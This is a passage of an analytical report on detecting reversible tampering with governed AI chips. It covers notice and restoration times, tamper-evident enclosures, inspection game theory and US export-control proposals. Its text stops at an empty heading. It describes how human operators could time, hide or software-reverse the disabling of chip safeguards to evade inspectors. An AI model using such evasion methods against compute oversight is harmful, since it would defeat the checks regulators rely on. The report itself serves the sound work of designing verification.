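# Unannounced and randomized inspections to catch reversible tampering with AI chips

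## Why an inspection with a known date can miss tampering

AI chips are specialised processors that companies use, often thousands at a time, to train and run AI systems. The largest systems depend on them, so governments have begun to restrict who may buy them, and some researchers want to build controls into the hardware. A *governed chip* is an AI chip with a built-in or attached safeguard that limits, records or reports its use. The safeguard might cap certain kinds of calculation, log the chip's work, or send a signal that others can use to work out where the chip is.

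The *operator* is the company or state that holds the chips and might tamper with them. The *inspectorate* is the body that checks the chips for tampering. Under national law, the operator would usually be a company and the inspectorate a regulator. Under a treaty, the operator might be a government or a firm acting for one, and the inspectorate might be an international agency.

Physical inspection works well against cheating that leaves marks, but it is harder to catch an operator who can switch a safeguard off and later restore it. If the operator knows the date of the visit, they can restore the safeguards beforehand, and inspectors will find every chip in order even if the safeguards were off the week before.

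### What a safeguard does, and why an operator might want it off

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a possible safeguard, meant to let a government confirm that nobody has trained a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. Firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip's basic functions, would occasionally take a snapshot of the part of the model in the chip's memory and compute a short fingerprint of it. The operator would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check the fingerprints against those records. The chip would run only approved firmware that its maker had cryptographically signed. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had already used a similar firmware mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics processors.

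Such a safeguard can slow training because the chip pauses for each snapshot, and the other chips in the run, which work in step with it, may have to wait. Avoiding that delay would hardly be worth risking a penalty for tampering. What the safeguard prevents gives stronger motives to tamper. An operator might want to train a larger model than the rules allow, skip safety work that its rivals have to pay for, or resell chips to a buyer barred by export law. A state might want a cyberweapon that a treaty forbids.

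Shavit treats the operator as a "covert adversary", a cryptography term for a party that will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply. An operator who does not mind exposure can turn the inspectors away, and Shavit regards refusal itself as a sign of guilt.

### Inspection as a backstop for on-chip security

In remote attestation, a chip proves cryptographically to a distant party which software it is running. Ideally, this would let the inspectorate collect trustworthy logs over a network without visiting. Shavit thinks remote attestation may be enough to deter most operators, but it may not deter a state or a very well-funded company. Such an operator has the chip in its own building for as long as it likes, and hardware security specialists generally accept that unlimited physical access lets an attacker defeat both the attestation and the firmware checks.

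Shavit therefore adds inspectors, who would pick a random sample of the operator's chips and either travel to the data centre or have the servers shipped to a neutral site, which may suit an operator who does not want strangers in the building. For each chip, they would first check that the serial number matched the one they asked for, so that the operator could not substitute another chip or hide a sale. They would then read the log and examine the chip for signs of tampering with the logging mechanism. The sample can be small because one incriminating chip is enough to expose a whole training run. For an operator with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that 771 chip checks a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations within 30 days.

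The date of an inspection matters little if tampering leaves lasting evidence. Shavit reasons that most attacks on hardware require physical damage that an operator could hardly hide from a later inspection, especially if the chips come in tamper-evident packaging. A hole drilled into a chip in March would still be there in June, even if the operator learned in April that inspectors were coming. But Shavit claims this only for most attacks, and the claim is an assumption of the design, not a trial result.

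### Tampering that leaves nothing to find

*Reversible tampering* means disabling a safeguard in a way that the operator can undo, so that a later inspection finds nothing. A *lasting violation* leaves a trace that the next inspection can still find after the violation has ended.

A speed limiter on a delivery van shows the difference between reversible and permanent tampering. Suppose the van's owner checks the limiter on the first Monday of every month. A driver who pulls out the limiter's fuse can speed for weeks, put the fuse back the night before each check, and pass every time. But if the driver disables the limiter by cutting a sealed cable, the damage will still be there at the next check, whatever day it falls on.

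Shavit mentions a chip version of the fuse in a footnote. If the chipmaker once signed firmware that lacks logging, an operator might keep running it and install the logging version only shortly before an inspection. Shavit proposes having the chips attest remotely, at some earlier time, that they already run the logging version. That should work against an ordinary operator, but it is weaker against the operators the inspections are meant to catch, because it relies on attestation, which physical access can undermine.

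Some chips lack attestation hardware, and Shavit suggests permanently attaching these to a host processor that has it. An operator who learned to separate the two and rejoin them without leaving a mark could tamper reversibly. Whether that is possible depends on how the manufacturer attaches them.

Even physically reversible tampering can show up in a chip's records. In Shavit's worked example, each chip saves a snapshot at random moments, once every ten days on average. A single chip has about a 37 percent chance of saving none in a given ten days, so one such gap is not suspicious. But if a thousand chips that should have been logging all save none over the same ten days, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the operator would have to offer another, perhaps that the chips were switched off. A good log can therefore leave lasting evidence of some reversible tampering, unless the operator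 can forge entries, which may be possible after breaking the chip's signing mechanism.

### Notice, detection and deterrence

*Notice* is the warning an operator gets before inspectors arrive. A visa application or flight booking can reveal a visit before the official letter does, and a long wait at the gate gives the operator more time after the inspectors arrive. *Effective notice* is the time from the operator's first sign of a coming inspection to the inspectors' access to the chips. An inspection can miss tampering if effective notice is at least as long as the *restoration time*, which is how long the operator needs to return the tampered chips to a state that passes inspection. The van driver needs a minute to replace the fuse, so even a surprise check at the depot fails if the guard telephones the driver first.

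Even a visit made while chips are tampered with can miss the tampering, because inspectors may sample the wrong chips or overlook a subtle change. The chance that such a visit finds the tampering is the *per-visit detection probability*. Inspectors can also raise a *false alarm*, which is a finding of tampering where there was none. Fuses can blow by themselves, and a chip with a failed component or a botched update could look much like one that somebody had altered. An accusation may lead to a prosecution or a diplomatic crisis, so an inspectorate cannot treat every oddity as proof of tampering. But the more proof it requires, the more real tampering it will miss.

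*Deterrence* means that the operator decides against tampering because of the consequences of being caught. The *deterrence condition* is that the expected loss from being caught (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) exceeds the expected gain from tampering. If the operator can always restore the chips before an announced visit, that probability is close to zero, and raising the fine adds very little to the expected loss.

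In game theory, choosing inspection dates is a *game* because each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. If the inspectorate always comes on Monday, the operator tampers from Tuesday to Saturday and restores the chips on Sunday. If the operator then tampered only on Wednesdays, the inspectorate would do best to come on Wednesday, the operator would do best to change days again, and so on without end. A player can avoid this cycle with a *mixed strategy*, in which it sets a probability for each possible action and lets chance pick among them. For example, an inspectorate might roll a die each morning and visit if it shows a six. There is then no date to leak until that morning, and even an operator who knows the rule cannot tell which days are safe.

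Shavit applies the same reasoning to snapshots taken inside the chip. They must come at random moments, because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in false data just before each one. Shavit also considers having a central server order the snapshots, but notes that the operator could hold back the server's signal until the swap was complete. The signal would in effect give the operator advance notice, as a known inspection date does, but on a much shorter timescale.

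*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), a study of how states have checked one another's compliance with nuclear treaties, concludes that confirming the presence and integrity of safeguards on chips would presumably require inspections. It sketches how an inspectorate could adapt methods that states have already accepted for nuclear sites, presenting the scheme as a hypothetical implementation, not a policy suggestion. The inspections would come at short notice and at random times, and would cover a random sample of chips. Short notice would leave the operator less time to restore tampered chips, random timing would keep it from planning around the visit, and random sampling would keep it from setting aside a clean batch to show inspectors.

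The nuclear record gives this some support. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of treaty: nonproliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. Earlier and weaker systems did fail. One that focused on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. A lack of known failures is also less reassuring for chips than for missiles, because successful reversible tampering would never become known.

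### What exists at the end of 2026

Nobody yet inspects governed chips for tampering or has tested a system for doing so. There are proposals, such as those by Shavit and Baker, as well as checks on where exported chips have gone, export licensing rules, and a bill in the US Congress.

The checks on exported chips are what export officials call end-use checks, in which someone confirms that the goods are still with the approved buyer and in the approved use. Nvidia makes such visits, and *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company will continue its "post-shipment verifications at customer sites", which are meant to ensure that products remain where they are permitted to be. Nvidia will also require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to run Fleet Intelligence, software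 that verifies the location and identity of its products and already monitors more than 100,000 of them. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which also cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that such methods locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. Fleet Intelligence also includes a cryptographic integrity check, but that is a form of on-chip security and has the weakness that Shavit describes. A visitor who only confirms that the right chips are in the right building would pass a chip whose safeguard somebody had disabled.

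The law also now controls more than the location of chips. A US Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An operator could break that rule without moving any chips.

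The bill that comes closest to chip inspections is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It had not become law by 4 December 2026, when Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Enactment looks likely because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the final text had not yet appeared.

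The Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of about four such mechanisms. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes others, including company attestations and location signals from the chip. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so it could meet its duty without sending anyone to a data centre.

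Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that even if the department did choose audits, the word "periodic" would not require them to be random or short-notice. Without one or the other, Rehman argues, the holders of the chips can move incriminating objects off-site before the auditors arrive. The wording supports the objection, though it would also allow the department to choose its dates at random.

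The committee's text addresses tampering in a separate reporting rule, which the Commerce Department would have to write within a year of enactment. The rule would require reports to the department whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not reached a prohibited recipient, including when there is evidence that someone disabled or deceived the mechanism. It must allow "reasonable time for persons to verify or repair" the mechanism. This is fair to an honest operator with a broken part and should prevent some false alarms, but an operator who had switched the safeguard off on purpose could use the same time to switch it back on.

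## How long tampering lasts and how quickly it can be undone

A warning or a repair period helps a cheating operator only if it leaves enough time to restore the safeguards. Inspection planners therefore have to estimate several durations before choosing dates.

### The timeline of a violation

In a violation, the operator first switches off the safeguards (the *disabling time*), then uses the chips illicitly, and finally restores the safeguards (the *restoration time*). These three periods together make up the *exposure time*, because an inspector who arrived during any of them would find at least some tampered chips. Effective notice is measured separately and may start in the middle of the illicit use.

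How long illicit use will last is easiest to estimate when the amount of forbidden work is known. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) estimates this for a uranium enrichment plant whose operator had understated its capacity by 20 percent. The hidden capacity would need 19 days to produce 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, the amount that international inspectors treat as significant. Undeclared cylinders would stay connected to the plant throughout, so an inspector could find them on any of those days.

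A large training run also needs a roughly known amount of computation. By Shavit's figures, a run of about 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about 12 days at full speed, or 1,000 of them nearly four months, though real runs are slower. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of chips working for multiple months.

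Other violations can be much shorter. A single job that runs an approved model for a forbidden purpose might take minutes, and Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers this kind of violation the hardest to catch.

### Why more visits cannot make up for long notice

If the operator starts restoring its chips at the first sign of a visit, inspectors can find tampering only when effective notice is shorter than the restoration time. Repeated visits can then help. For example, ten independent visits that each have a one-in-ten chance of finding tampering have about a 65 percent chance of finding it at least once. But when notice is longer than the restoration time, each visit has no chance of success, so adding visits does not help.

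Frequent visits do reduce the operator's working time. For example, an operator that needs four days to restore its chips and four more to disable them again would lose 96 days a year to monthly visits. It could also make a mistake during each restoration, such as forgetting a rack. But a well-rehearsed operator will make few mistakes, and an inspectorate that relies on them cannot say how likely it is to catch anyone.

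The inspectorate controls only part of the notice an operator effectively gets. *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities* (Curtis, Gitau and colleagues, 2013), a study of nuclear sites, lists reasons why inspectors may have to wait after they arrive. A government escort may be late, the relevant staff may be away, the inspectors may have to take a safety course, or the guards may not know what to do. Some of these delays are genuine and an operator can invent others, so a planner should count the longest plausible wait as part of the notice.

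### How restoration time depends on chips and technicians

If technicians have to undo the tampering by hand, the restoration time is roughly the number of chips times the hours each one needs, divided by the number of technicians at work.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 chips have been tampered with and each takes half an hour to restore. Restoring them all would take 5,000 hours of work, or 100 hours with 50 technicians on duty at all times, in shifts. With 24 hours' notice, the technicians could restore 2,400 chips. The other 7,600 would still be altered, so even a small random sample would almost certainly include one.

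An operator can do the same calculation in advance and tamper with only the 2,400 chips its technicians could restore in time. The training run from Shavit's figures would then take 48 days instead of 12. Short notice therefore limits how large a violation an operator can safely attempt. Boyer and colleagues recount that operators of centrifuge plants agreed in the early 1980s to let inspectors into their centrifuge halls within two hours. With two hours' notice, the 50 technicians could restore only 200 chips, and the run on those chips would take about 19 months. Each extra hour that inspectors were kept at the gate would let the technicians restore another 100 chips.

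The operator could use more technicians, but each is a possible witness. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a design study for tamper-protected hardware that would check how AI chips are used, Petrie and Aarne (2025) expect a cheating company to involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. But they note that dozens of Volkswagen employees helped make the technical changes that let the company's cars pass emissions tests. A state might assign hundreds of specialists. In the illustration, 209 technicians could restore all 10,000 chips within 24 hours, so a notice period short enough to catch a company may be too long to catch a state.

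The time per chip also depends on how many chips a technician can restore at once. In Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, each compute tray holds four. If half an hour's work restored a whole tray, the 50 technicians would need 25 hours instead of 100. Designers influence this number when they decide whether a protective enclosure surrounds one chip, a tray, a rack or something larger. Petrie and Aarne think larger enclosures would probably be quicker to develop, but point out that an attacker who defeats one gains access to many chips. That attacker would also have fewer enclosures to restore before an inspection.

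Industrial methods could shorten the work further. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Those workshops did not need to hide or reverse their work, so the reports show only that people can modify this kind of hardware in bulk.

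Sampling can make restoration easier if the operator learns too early which chips will be inspected. Under Baker's sampling scheme, inspectors name chips and the operator gives them access. If the operator received a list of 100 chips before the inspectors were in the building, its 50 technicians could restore just those chips in an hour and leave the other 9,900 alone. The inspectors should therefore name the sample only once they are inside and can go straight to the chips. Shavit's alternative of shipping sampled servers to a neutral site has the same weakness unless somebody watches the servers from the moment the inspectors name them.

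The operator may not have to restore every chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest it could report a small number of tampered chips as lost or otherwise unavailable. Ordinary breakdowns would make this believable. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 chips that had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. The operator might be able to explain a few dozen missing chips as under repair, but not 7,600.

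### When software can undo the change in seconds

These calculations no longer apply if the operator can reverse the tampering with software. One command can reach every chip on a site, so the restoration time hardly depends on the number of chips or technicians. Restoring the chips might take a few seconds, or some minutes if they have to restart. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that found a flaw in a safeguard's logic could develop a way to exploit it across all its chips.

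Inspectors need longer than that just to walk from the entrance to the machine hall, so an unannounced visit would find no more than one announced a year ahead. To catch the violation, they need a record that was made while it was happening and that the operator cannot later rewrite. One example is the log of network traffic that Cankaya proposes to fix cryptographically as the chips work.

Recording that starts when the inspectorate announces its visit would be too late to catch software tampering, because the operator could undo the change before the recording began. It can work at an enrichment plant, because disconnecting and moving a cylinder takes time and is easy to see. Boyer and colleagues suggest switching on cameras there when the visit is announced, to catch the operator removing undeclared cylinders.

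### Sorting tampering by speed and trace

An inspectorate needs to know how quickly an operator can undo each kind of tampering and what remains afterwards. The table sorts the main kinds by these two properties. Its times are rough estimates based on the type of work involved, because measurements are lacking.

| Kind of tampering | Time to undo it | Trace left afterwards | Does short notice help? |
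|---|---|---|---|
| Physical change that damages the chip or its enclosure | The operator cannot undo it | Lasting damage | Inspectors can manage without it |
| Physical change that leaves no mark | Hours to weeks, depending on chips and technicians | None | Yes, if notice is shorter than the restoration time |
| Hidden connections between groups of chips | Minutes to hours | Little or none | Only if notice is very short |
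| Altered firmware or software | Seconds to minutes | None, unless a record survives | No |
| Forbidden work disguised as permitted work | Nothing to undo | None on the hardware | No |
| Backdoor added during design or manufacture | The operator leaves it in place | The backdoor itself | No |

A backdoor is always present, so the difficulty is recognising it. Disguised work exploits loosely written rules and leaves the safeguard intact, so even a perfect examination of the chip would find no tampering.

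Inspectors can catch a violation even after long notice if it leaves a lasting trace. This was a central point in the debate over the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suspected an undeclared site, Iran could dispute their request for access for up to 24 days. Acton (2015), in *Iran Ain’t Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal*, argued that this would make no material difference to finding undeclared nuclear activities, because inspectors can detect minute traces of nuclear material years later. Iran had tried to clean its Kalaye Electric factory after 2002, and Syria had tried to clean the site of a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, but the IAEA found nuclear material at both. Acton thought a perfect clean-up, if possible at all, would take many months, far longer than 24 days.

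Critics of the agreement worried about work that leaves no such trace. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors’ Access to Suspicious Sites* added a 30-day dispute procedure to the 24-day period, for a possible delay of 54 days. It argued that Iran could use that time to clean up a weapons research laboratory, which need not contain radioactive material. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director of the IAEA, accepted that nobody could erase a sizable facility in three weeks without leaving traces, but he thought smaller-scale work was the more likely risk (quoted in Hot Air's *24-day period for nuke inspections in Iran deal is challenged*, 2015).

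The two sides were mostly talking about different activities, so both could be right. The extra 30 days may matter less than the critics suggested because, by Acton's account, Iran would already be openly in breach on day 25.

Reversible tampering with chips is closer to weapons research than to uranium enrichment, because it may leave no evidence. Enrichment leaves uranium particles behind regardless of the owner's wishes, but a software change leaves a trace after the operator reverses it only if the chip's designers provided a way to record it.

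### Whether tamper-evident hardware is enough

Hardware is *tamper-evident* if an inspector can quickly and cheaply tell that someone has attacked it, even if nothing stopped the attack. With good tamper evidence, physical tampering that would otherwise be reversible leaves a lasting trace, so inspectors could still find it after giving weeks of notice.

Petrie and Aarne conclude that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. They want self-disabling hardware only where a safeguard must also hold against an operator willing to cheat openly. One option they describe is an enclosure whose electrical properties generate a secret key. Opening it changes those properties, so the device can no longer produce the key it needs to sign its reports.

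*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes checking chips for tampering as "easy if we have good tamper-evident chips to begin with". Such chips may be hard to get. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) finds only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. O'Gara and colleagues add that existing methods have not been extensively tested on high-performance AI chips, whose enclosures must let out a lot of heat without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but doubt that anyone could secretly break the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips.

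Cankaya does not expect complete protection against a highly capable attacker in the near future, and so assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes keeping inspectors at a facility at all times, which would reduce the effective notice before an inspection to almost nothing.

Even an excellent enclosure reveals only interference with the enclosure itself. An operator can change the software through the chip's normal connections without disturbing the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne make protection against such non-invasive attacks a separate design requirement, and their conclusion about tamper evidence depends on meeting it.

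There seem to be no published measurements of how long an operator would need to restore tampered AI chips. Petrie and Aarne explain that the spread of a hardware attack across many chips depends on how often modifications succeed, what equipment is available, and how much time and money each modification takes. They do not estimate the hours required, and they say the cost per device of defeating the best enclosures is difficult to estimate.

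The operator is likely to know much better than the inspectorate how long it needs to restore tampered chips. Cankaya points out that attackers can practise in secret on replicas of the monitoring system. An operator could time its restorations in the same way. The inspectorate could make its own estimate by hiring specialists to tamper with chips and timing how long they take to restore them. Baker and colleagues call for this kind of adversarial testing of verification methods in general. The inspectorate would have to repeat the test, because some tools for attacking hardware are becoming cheaper and easier to obtain, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

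Until such tests exist, it is safer to base the notice period on the shortest plausible restoration time, and to assume that the operator needs only seconds to restore any safeguard that software can switch off.

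## Deciding whether inspection dates must be unpredictable

Reversible tampering seems to call for unpredictable inspection dates, because an operator that can work out the date in advance can have more notice than it needs to restore the chips. However, mathematicians have found conditions under which an inspectorate can announce every date without making its inspections less effective. Whether those results apply to chips depends on what happens to a violation between visits and on what the operator can see.

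### Detecting early and detecting in time

An *inspection game* is a mathematical model in which an inspectorate with limited resources checks on an operator who may break the rules and chooses when. In *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), Avenhaus and Krieger trace these games to Cold War studies of arms control. They think the first genuine one in the open literature was probably a 1962 game by Melvin Dresher, who suggested using it to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Another important game came from engineering, where Diamond asked in 1982 when to check a machine that may fail unnoticed, assuming the failure comes at the worst possible moment. Avenhaus and Krieger adapted Diamond's game to nuclear plants, where inspectors make interim visits between two annual inventories.

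A game of this kind needs a measure of success. The IAEA's 1972 model for safeguards agreements contains two, "timely detection" of diverted nuclear material and deterrence "by the risk of early detection".

If the aim is *early detection*, the inspectorate wants to minimize the time between the start of a violation and its discovery, and the operator wants to maximize it. Even one day matters, so the inspectorate would rather find a violation after 100 days than after 101.

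If the aim is detection within a *critical time*, inspectors must detect a violation before that time runs out, but detecting it even earlier has no added value. For nuclear material, the critical time is how long a state would need to turn the material into parts for a bomb. The IAEA's figures range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. Finding that plutonium is missing two days after it was taken is therefore no better than finding out after six days, but eight days is too late.

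The best known results about announcing dates concern early detection of a lasting violation.

### One visit against a lasting violation

A simple model covers a period of length 1, such as a year. Thorough inspections at the start and end of the year find any violation with certainty, and the inspectorate can make one visit in between, at time *t*. The operator starts a violation at time *s* and continues it until an inspection finds it. If the visit comes after the violation starts, the violation lasts *t* − *s*. If the visit comes before, the violation lasts for the rest of the year, a duration of 1 − *s*.

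Suppose the operator has to choose its starting date at the beginning of the year and cannot change it later. If the inspectorate always came on a known date, such as 1 July, the operator could start on 1 January or just after the visit, and would have about half a year either way. The inspectorate does better by drawing the date at random.

The inspectorate can find the right probabilities by considering an operator that might delay its start by one day. By delaying, the operator loses a day of violation. But if the visit falls on that day, the operator starts after the inspectors have left and can continue until the end of the year, gaining 1 − *s*. The inspectorate wants the loss and the possible gain to cancel out, so that no starting date is better than another. They cancel if the probability density of a visit at time *t* is 1/(1 − *t*).

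This density rises during the year, and the total probability reaches 1 at *t* = 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 0.632, where *e* ≈ 2.718, so the inspectorate never visits after about 19 August. To draw a date, it can pick a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and visit at time 1 − *e*^(−*u*). For example, *u* = 0.5 gives a visit in late May.

Against this schedule, the operator can expect its violation to last 1/*e* of the year, or about 134 days, whichever date it chooses up to the cut-off. Starting after the cut-off would leave it less than that before the final inspection. The operator's best strategy is to start on the first day with probability of about 37 percent and otherwise pick a random date before the cut-off.

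Inspectors can get most of this advantage even if they can come only on certain dates. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, calculated the expected duration for different numbers of evenly spaced possible dates. With three possible dates it is 0.458 of the year, with 12 it is 0.392, and with 100 it is 0.371, which is close to 1/*e*. Being able to come at any hour therefore adds little once the inspectorate has a dozen dates to choose from.

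### When the operator can wait and watch

An operator does not usually have to choose in advance when to tamper with its chips. It knows when inspectors have visited, so it can wait until they leave to start tampering.

This overturns the result. The random date falls, on average, about 0.368 of the way through the year. An operator who waited for the visit and started tampering right after it would have an average of 0.632 of the year left, or about 231 days, which is longer than if the inspectorate had announced a visit for 1 July.

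In this game, the best inspection date against an operator who can wait is fixed. If the inspectorate visits at time *t*, the operator can start tampering at once and be found at the visit, for a duration of *t*, or start just after the visit and be found at the end of the year, for a duration of 1 − *t*. The longer of these two durations is smallest at *t* = 1/2, so the inspectorate should visit at midyear, and the expected duration is half a year.

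The inspectorate can announce this date. Knowing it does not help the operator, who gets the same half year of tampering before detection whether it starts before or after the visit. Avenhaus and Krieger report that practitioners sometimes find this hard to accept and want to randomize anyway. In the model, a random date with the same average would do equally well.

The same reasoning works for several visits, including visits that can miss the violation. Let *k* be the number of visits and β the chance that a visit misses a violation in progress, which is 1 minus the per-visit detection probability. For a period of length 1, Avenhaus and Krieger prove that the expected duration is

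1/(*k* + 1 − *k*β).

With one perfect visit, this is half the year. With four visits that each miss a fifth of violations, it is 1/4.2 of the year, or 87 days. The best dates are still fixed and equally spaced, but they come somewhat earlier in the year than they would if every visit were perfect, because this leaves more time for later visits to catch what earlier ones missed. In the four-visit example, inspectors come about every 70 days, leaving 87 days between the last visit and the final inspection.

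The table compares the two situations, assuming perfect visits. Each figure is the expected duration of a lasting violation when detection is certain at the end of the year.

| Visits between the annual inspections | Operator chooses its start in advance | Operator can wait and watch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 days | 183 days |
| 2 | 78 days | 122 days |
| 3 | 55 days | 91 days |
| 12 | 15 days | 28 days |

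With many visits, unpredictable dates cut the time that tampering goes undetected almost in half, but only if the operator cannot see the visits. In Diamond's solution for several visits, a single random number determines all the dates, so an operator who knew the method and saw the first visit could calculate the rest.

Avenhaus and Krieger associate instruments and remote surveillance with visits that the operator cannot observe, and on-site inspections with visits that it can. For governed chips, the first column could therefore apply to an inspectorate that reads chip logs over a network without the operator noticing. Inspections inside a data centre belong in the second column, where announced dates are good enough as long as the violation is still there when the inspectors arrive.

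### When the operator can undo the violation

In all these games, a violation continues until an inspection finds it, and the inspection at the end of the year always succeeds. Both assumptions are reasonable for nuclear material. A plant that has lost several kilograms of plutonium will still be short of it at the annual inventory, unless it can bring the plutonium back or falsify the accounts.

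Reversible tampering removes both, because the operator can restore the chips before the final inspection as easily as before an announced visit at midyear.

The best random schedule for a single visit in nuclear safeguards also fails here, because it depends on the final inspection at the end of the year. The inspectorate stops visiting after 19 August only because the final inspection is certain to detect an operator who starts later, and will do so soon enough. If the operator can restore its chips before that inspection, it can tamper safely during the last 134 days of every year. The large training run from Shavit's figures might need only 12 of those days.

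A simpler game suits reversible tampering better. It divides the year into *n* equal time slots, and the inspectorate visits in *k* of them. The operator tampers in one slot and leaves no trace, so only a visit in that slot can find the tampering. In the simplest version, effective notice is shorter than the restoration time, a visit in the right slot always finds the tampering, and the operator cannot change its plan after seeing a visit.

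If the inspectorate announces its *k* slots, the operator tampers during one of the others and the inspectorate catches nothing. Increasing *k* doesn't help unless the inspectorate visits in every slot.

If the inspectorate instead chooses *k* of the *n* slots at random, with every set of *k* slots equally likely, the operator faces a *k*/*n* chance of a visit whichever slot it picks. The inspectorate cannot guarantee a higher chance, because the operator can also pick its slot at random, and *k* visits can cover only *k* of the *n* slots.

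For example, four random visits in a 52-week year would have a 4/52 chance, or about 8 percent, of catching a one-week violation. Twelve visits would raise this to 23 percent. If visits can miss the tampering, the inspectorate has to multiply these figures by the probability that a single visit detects it. If that probability is 80 percent, twelve visits would catch about 18 percent of one-week violations.

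Four perfect announced visits a year would eventually find every lasting violation. Against reversible tampering, four announced visits find nothing, and four random ones find one violation in 13. Catching reversible tampering therefore requires random dates, but a few random visits a year do not make detection likely.

The slot game is a critical-time game in another form. In one critical-time game that Avenhaus and Krieger analyse, an inspection is in time only if it comes at the end of the period in which the violation began. With two periods, one inspection and no false alarms, the inspectorate should inspect in each period with probability one half. With three periods and two inspections, the chance of an inspection in each period approaches two thirds as false alarms become negligible. Both results agree with *k*/*n*. Finding a plutonium violation late is useless because the bomb parts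 may already exist, whereas reversible tampering leaves nothing to find once the operator undoes it, and the operator chooses when to do that.

Avenhaus and Krieger describe a closely related model in which smugglers try to cross a strait at night and customs officers can patrol only on some nights. Once the crew has landed and gone home, a patrol the next night is no use. Avenhaus and Krieger know of no real application of smuggling models in the open literature, but they suspect that customs services may keep some confidential.

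False alarms make the optimal probabilities slightly unequal. In the two-period game, an operator that waits until the second period to violate the rules risks being falsely accused in the first. This makes waiting slightly less attractive, so the inspectorate should choose the first period with a probability slightly above one half.

### A fixed number of visits can run out

The result *k*/*n* assumed that the operator could not react to visits, but a data centre operator can, which creates a problem even when every date is random.

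If the operator knows that the inspectorate makes exactly one visit a year, it can wait for that visit and then tamper safely for the rest of the year, without having to predict the date. If inspectors arrive in March, for example, it can tamper from April to December. If they don't arrive until December, it can decide not to tamper that year.

Dresher's game has this feature, because both sides decide step by step. A small version with two slots, one visit and invented payoffs shows how much the operator gains. The operator gets 1 for tampering undetected, −1 for being caught and 0 for complying.

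If the operator could not see the visit, the inspectorate would choose each slot with probability one half. Tampering would then succeed half the time, for an average payoff of 0, which is no better than complying.

If the operator can watch the first slot before deciding about the second, it can either tamper at once or wait. Tampering at once gives it 1 − 2*q* on average, where *q* is the probability of a visit in the first slot. If it waits and the visit comes in the first slot, it can tamper safely in the second and gets 1. Otherwise it knows that a visit is coming, complies, and gets 0, so waiting gives it *q* on average. The inspectorate does best by making the two averages equal, with *q* = 1/3. Even so, the operator gains 1/3 on average, purely from seeing whether the visit has already happened.

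The inspectorate can remove this advantage by not fixing the number of visits in advance. Suppose it tosses a coin at the start of each slot and visits if the coin lands heads. It still makes one visit on average, but a visit in the first slot no longer makes the second slot safe. The operator faces a one-half chance of inspection in either slot, so it gains nothing by waiting. But the inspectorate will sometimes make two visits and sometimes none.

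Under a *memoryless schedule*, the chance of a visit tomorrow is the same however recent the last visit was. If an inspectorate visits each of *n* time slots with an independent probability of *k*/*n*, it makes *k* visits on average, and the detection probability stays at *k*/*n* even against an operator who watches everything.

Existing inspection agreements often cap the number of visits in a year. An operator who sees the inspectorate reach the cap in September knows that there will be no more inspections that year.

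*Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists whether operators can observe inspections among the assumptions that most affect whether dates must be unpredictable. At the time, the IAEA was replacing some of its scheduled interim inspections with fewer unannounced ones. That change might or might not speed up detection at a plant where violations last until the next inventory, but it would give inspectors some chance of catching reversible tampering, which operators could undo before a scheduled visit.

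### Violations that last for several weeks

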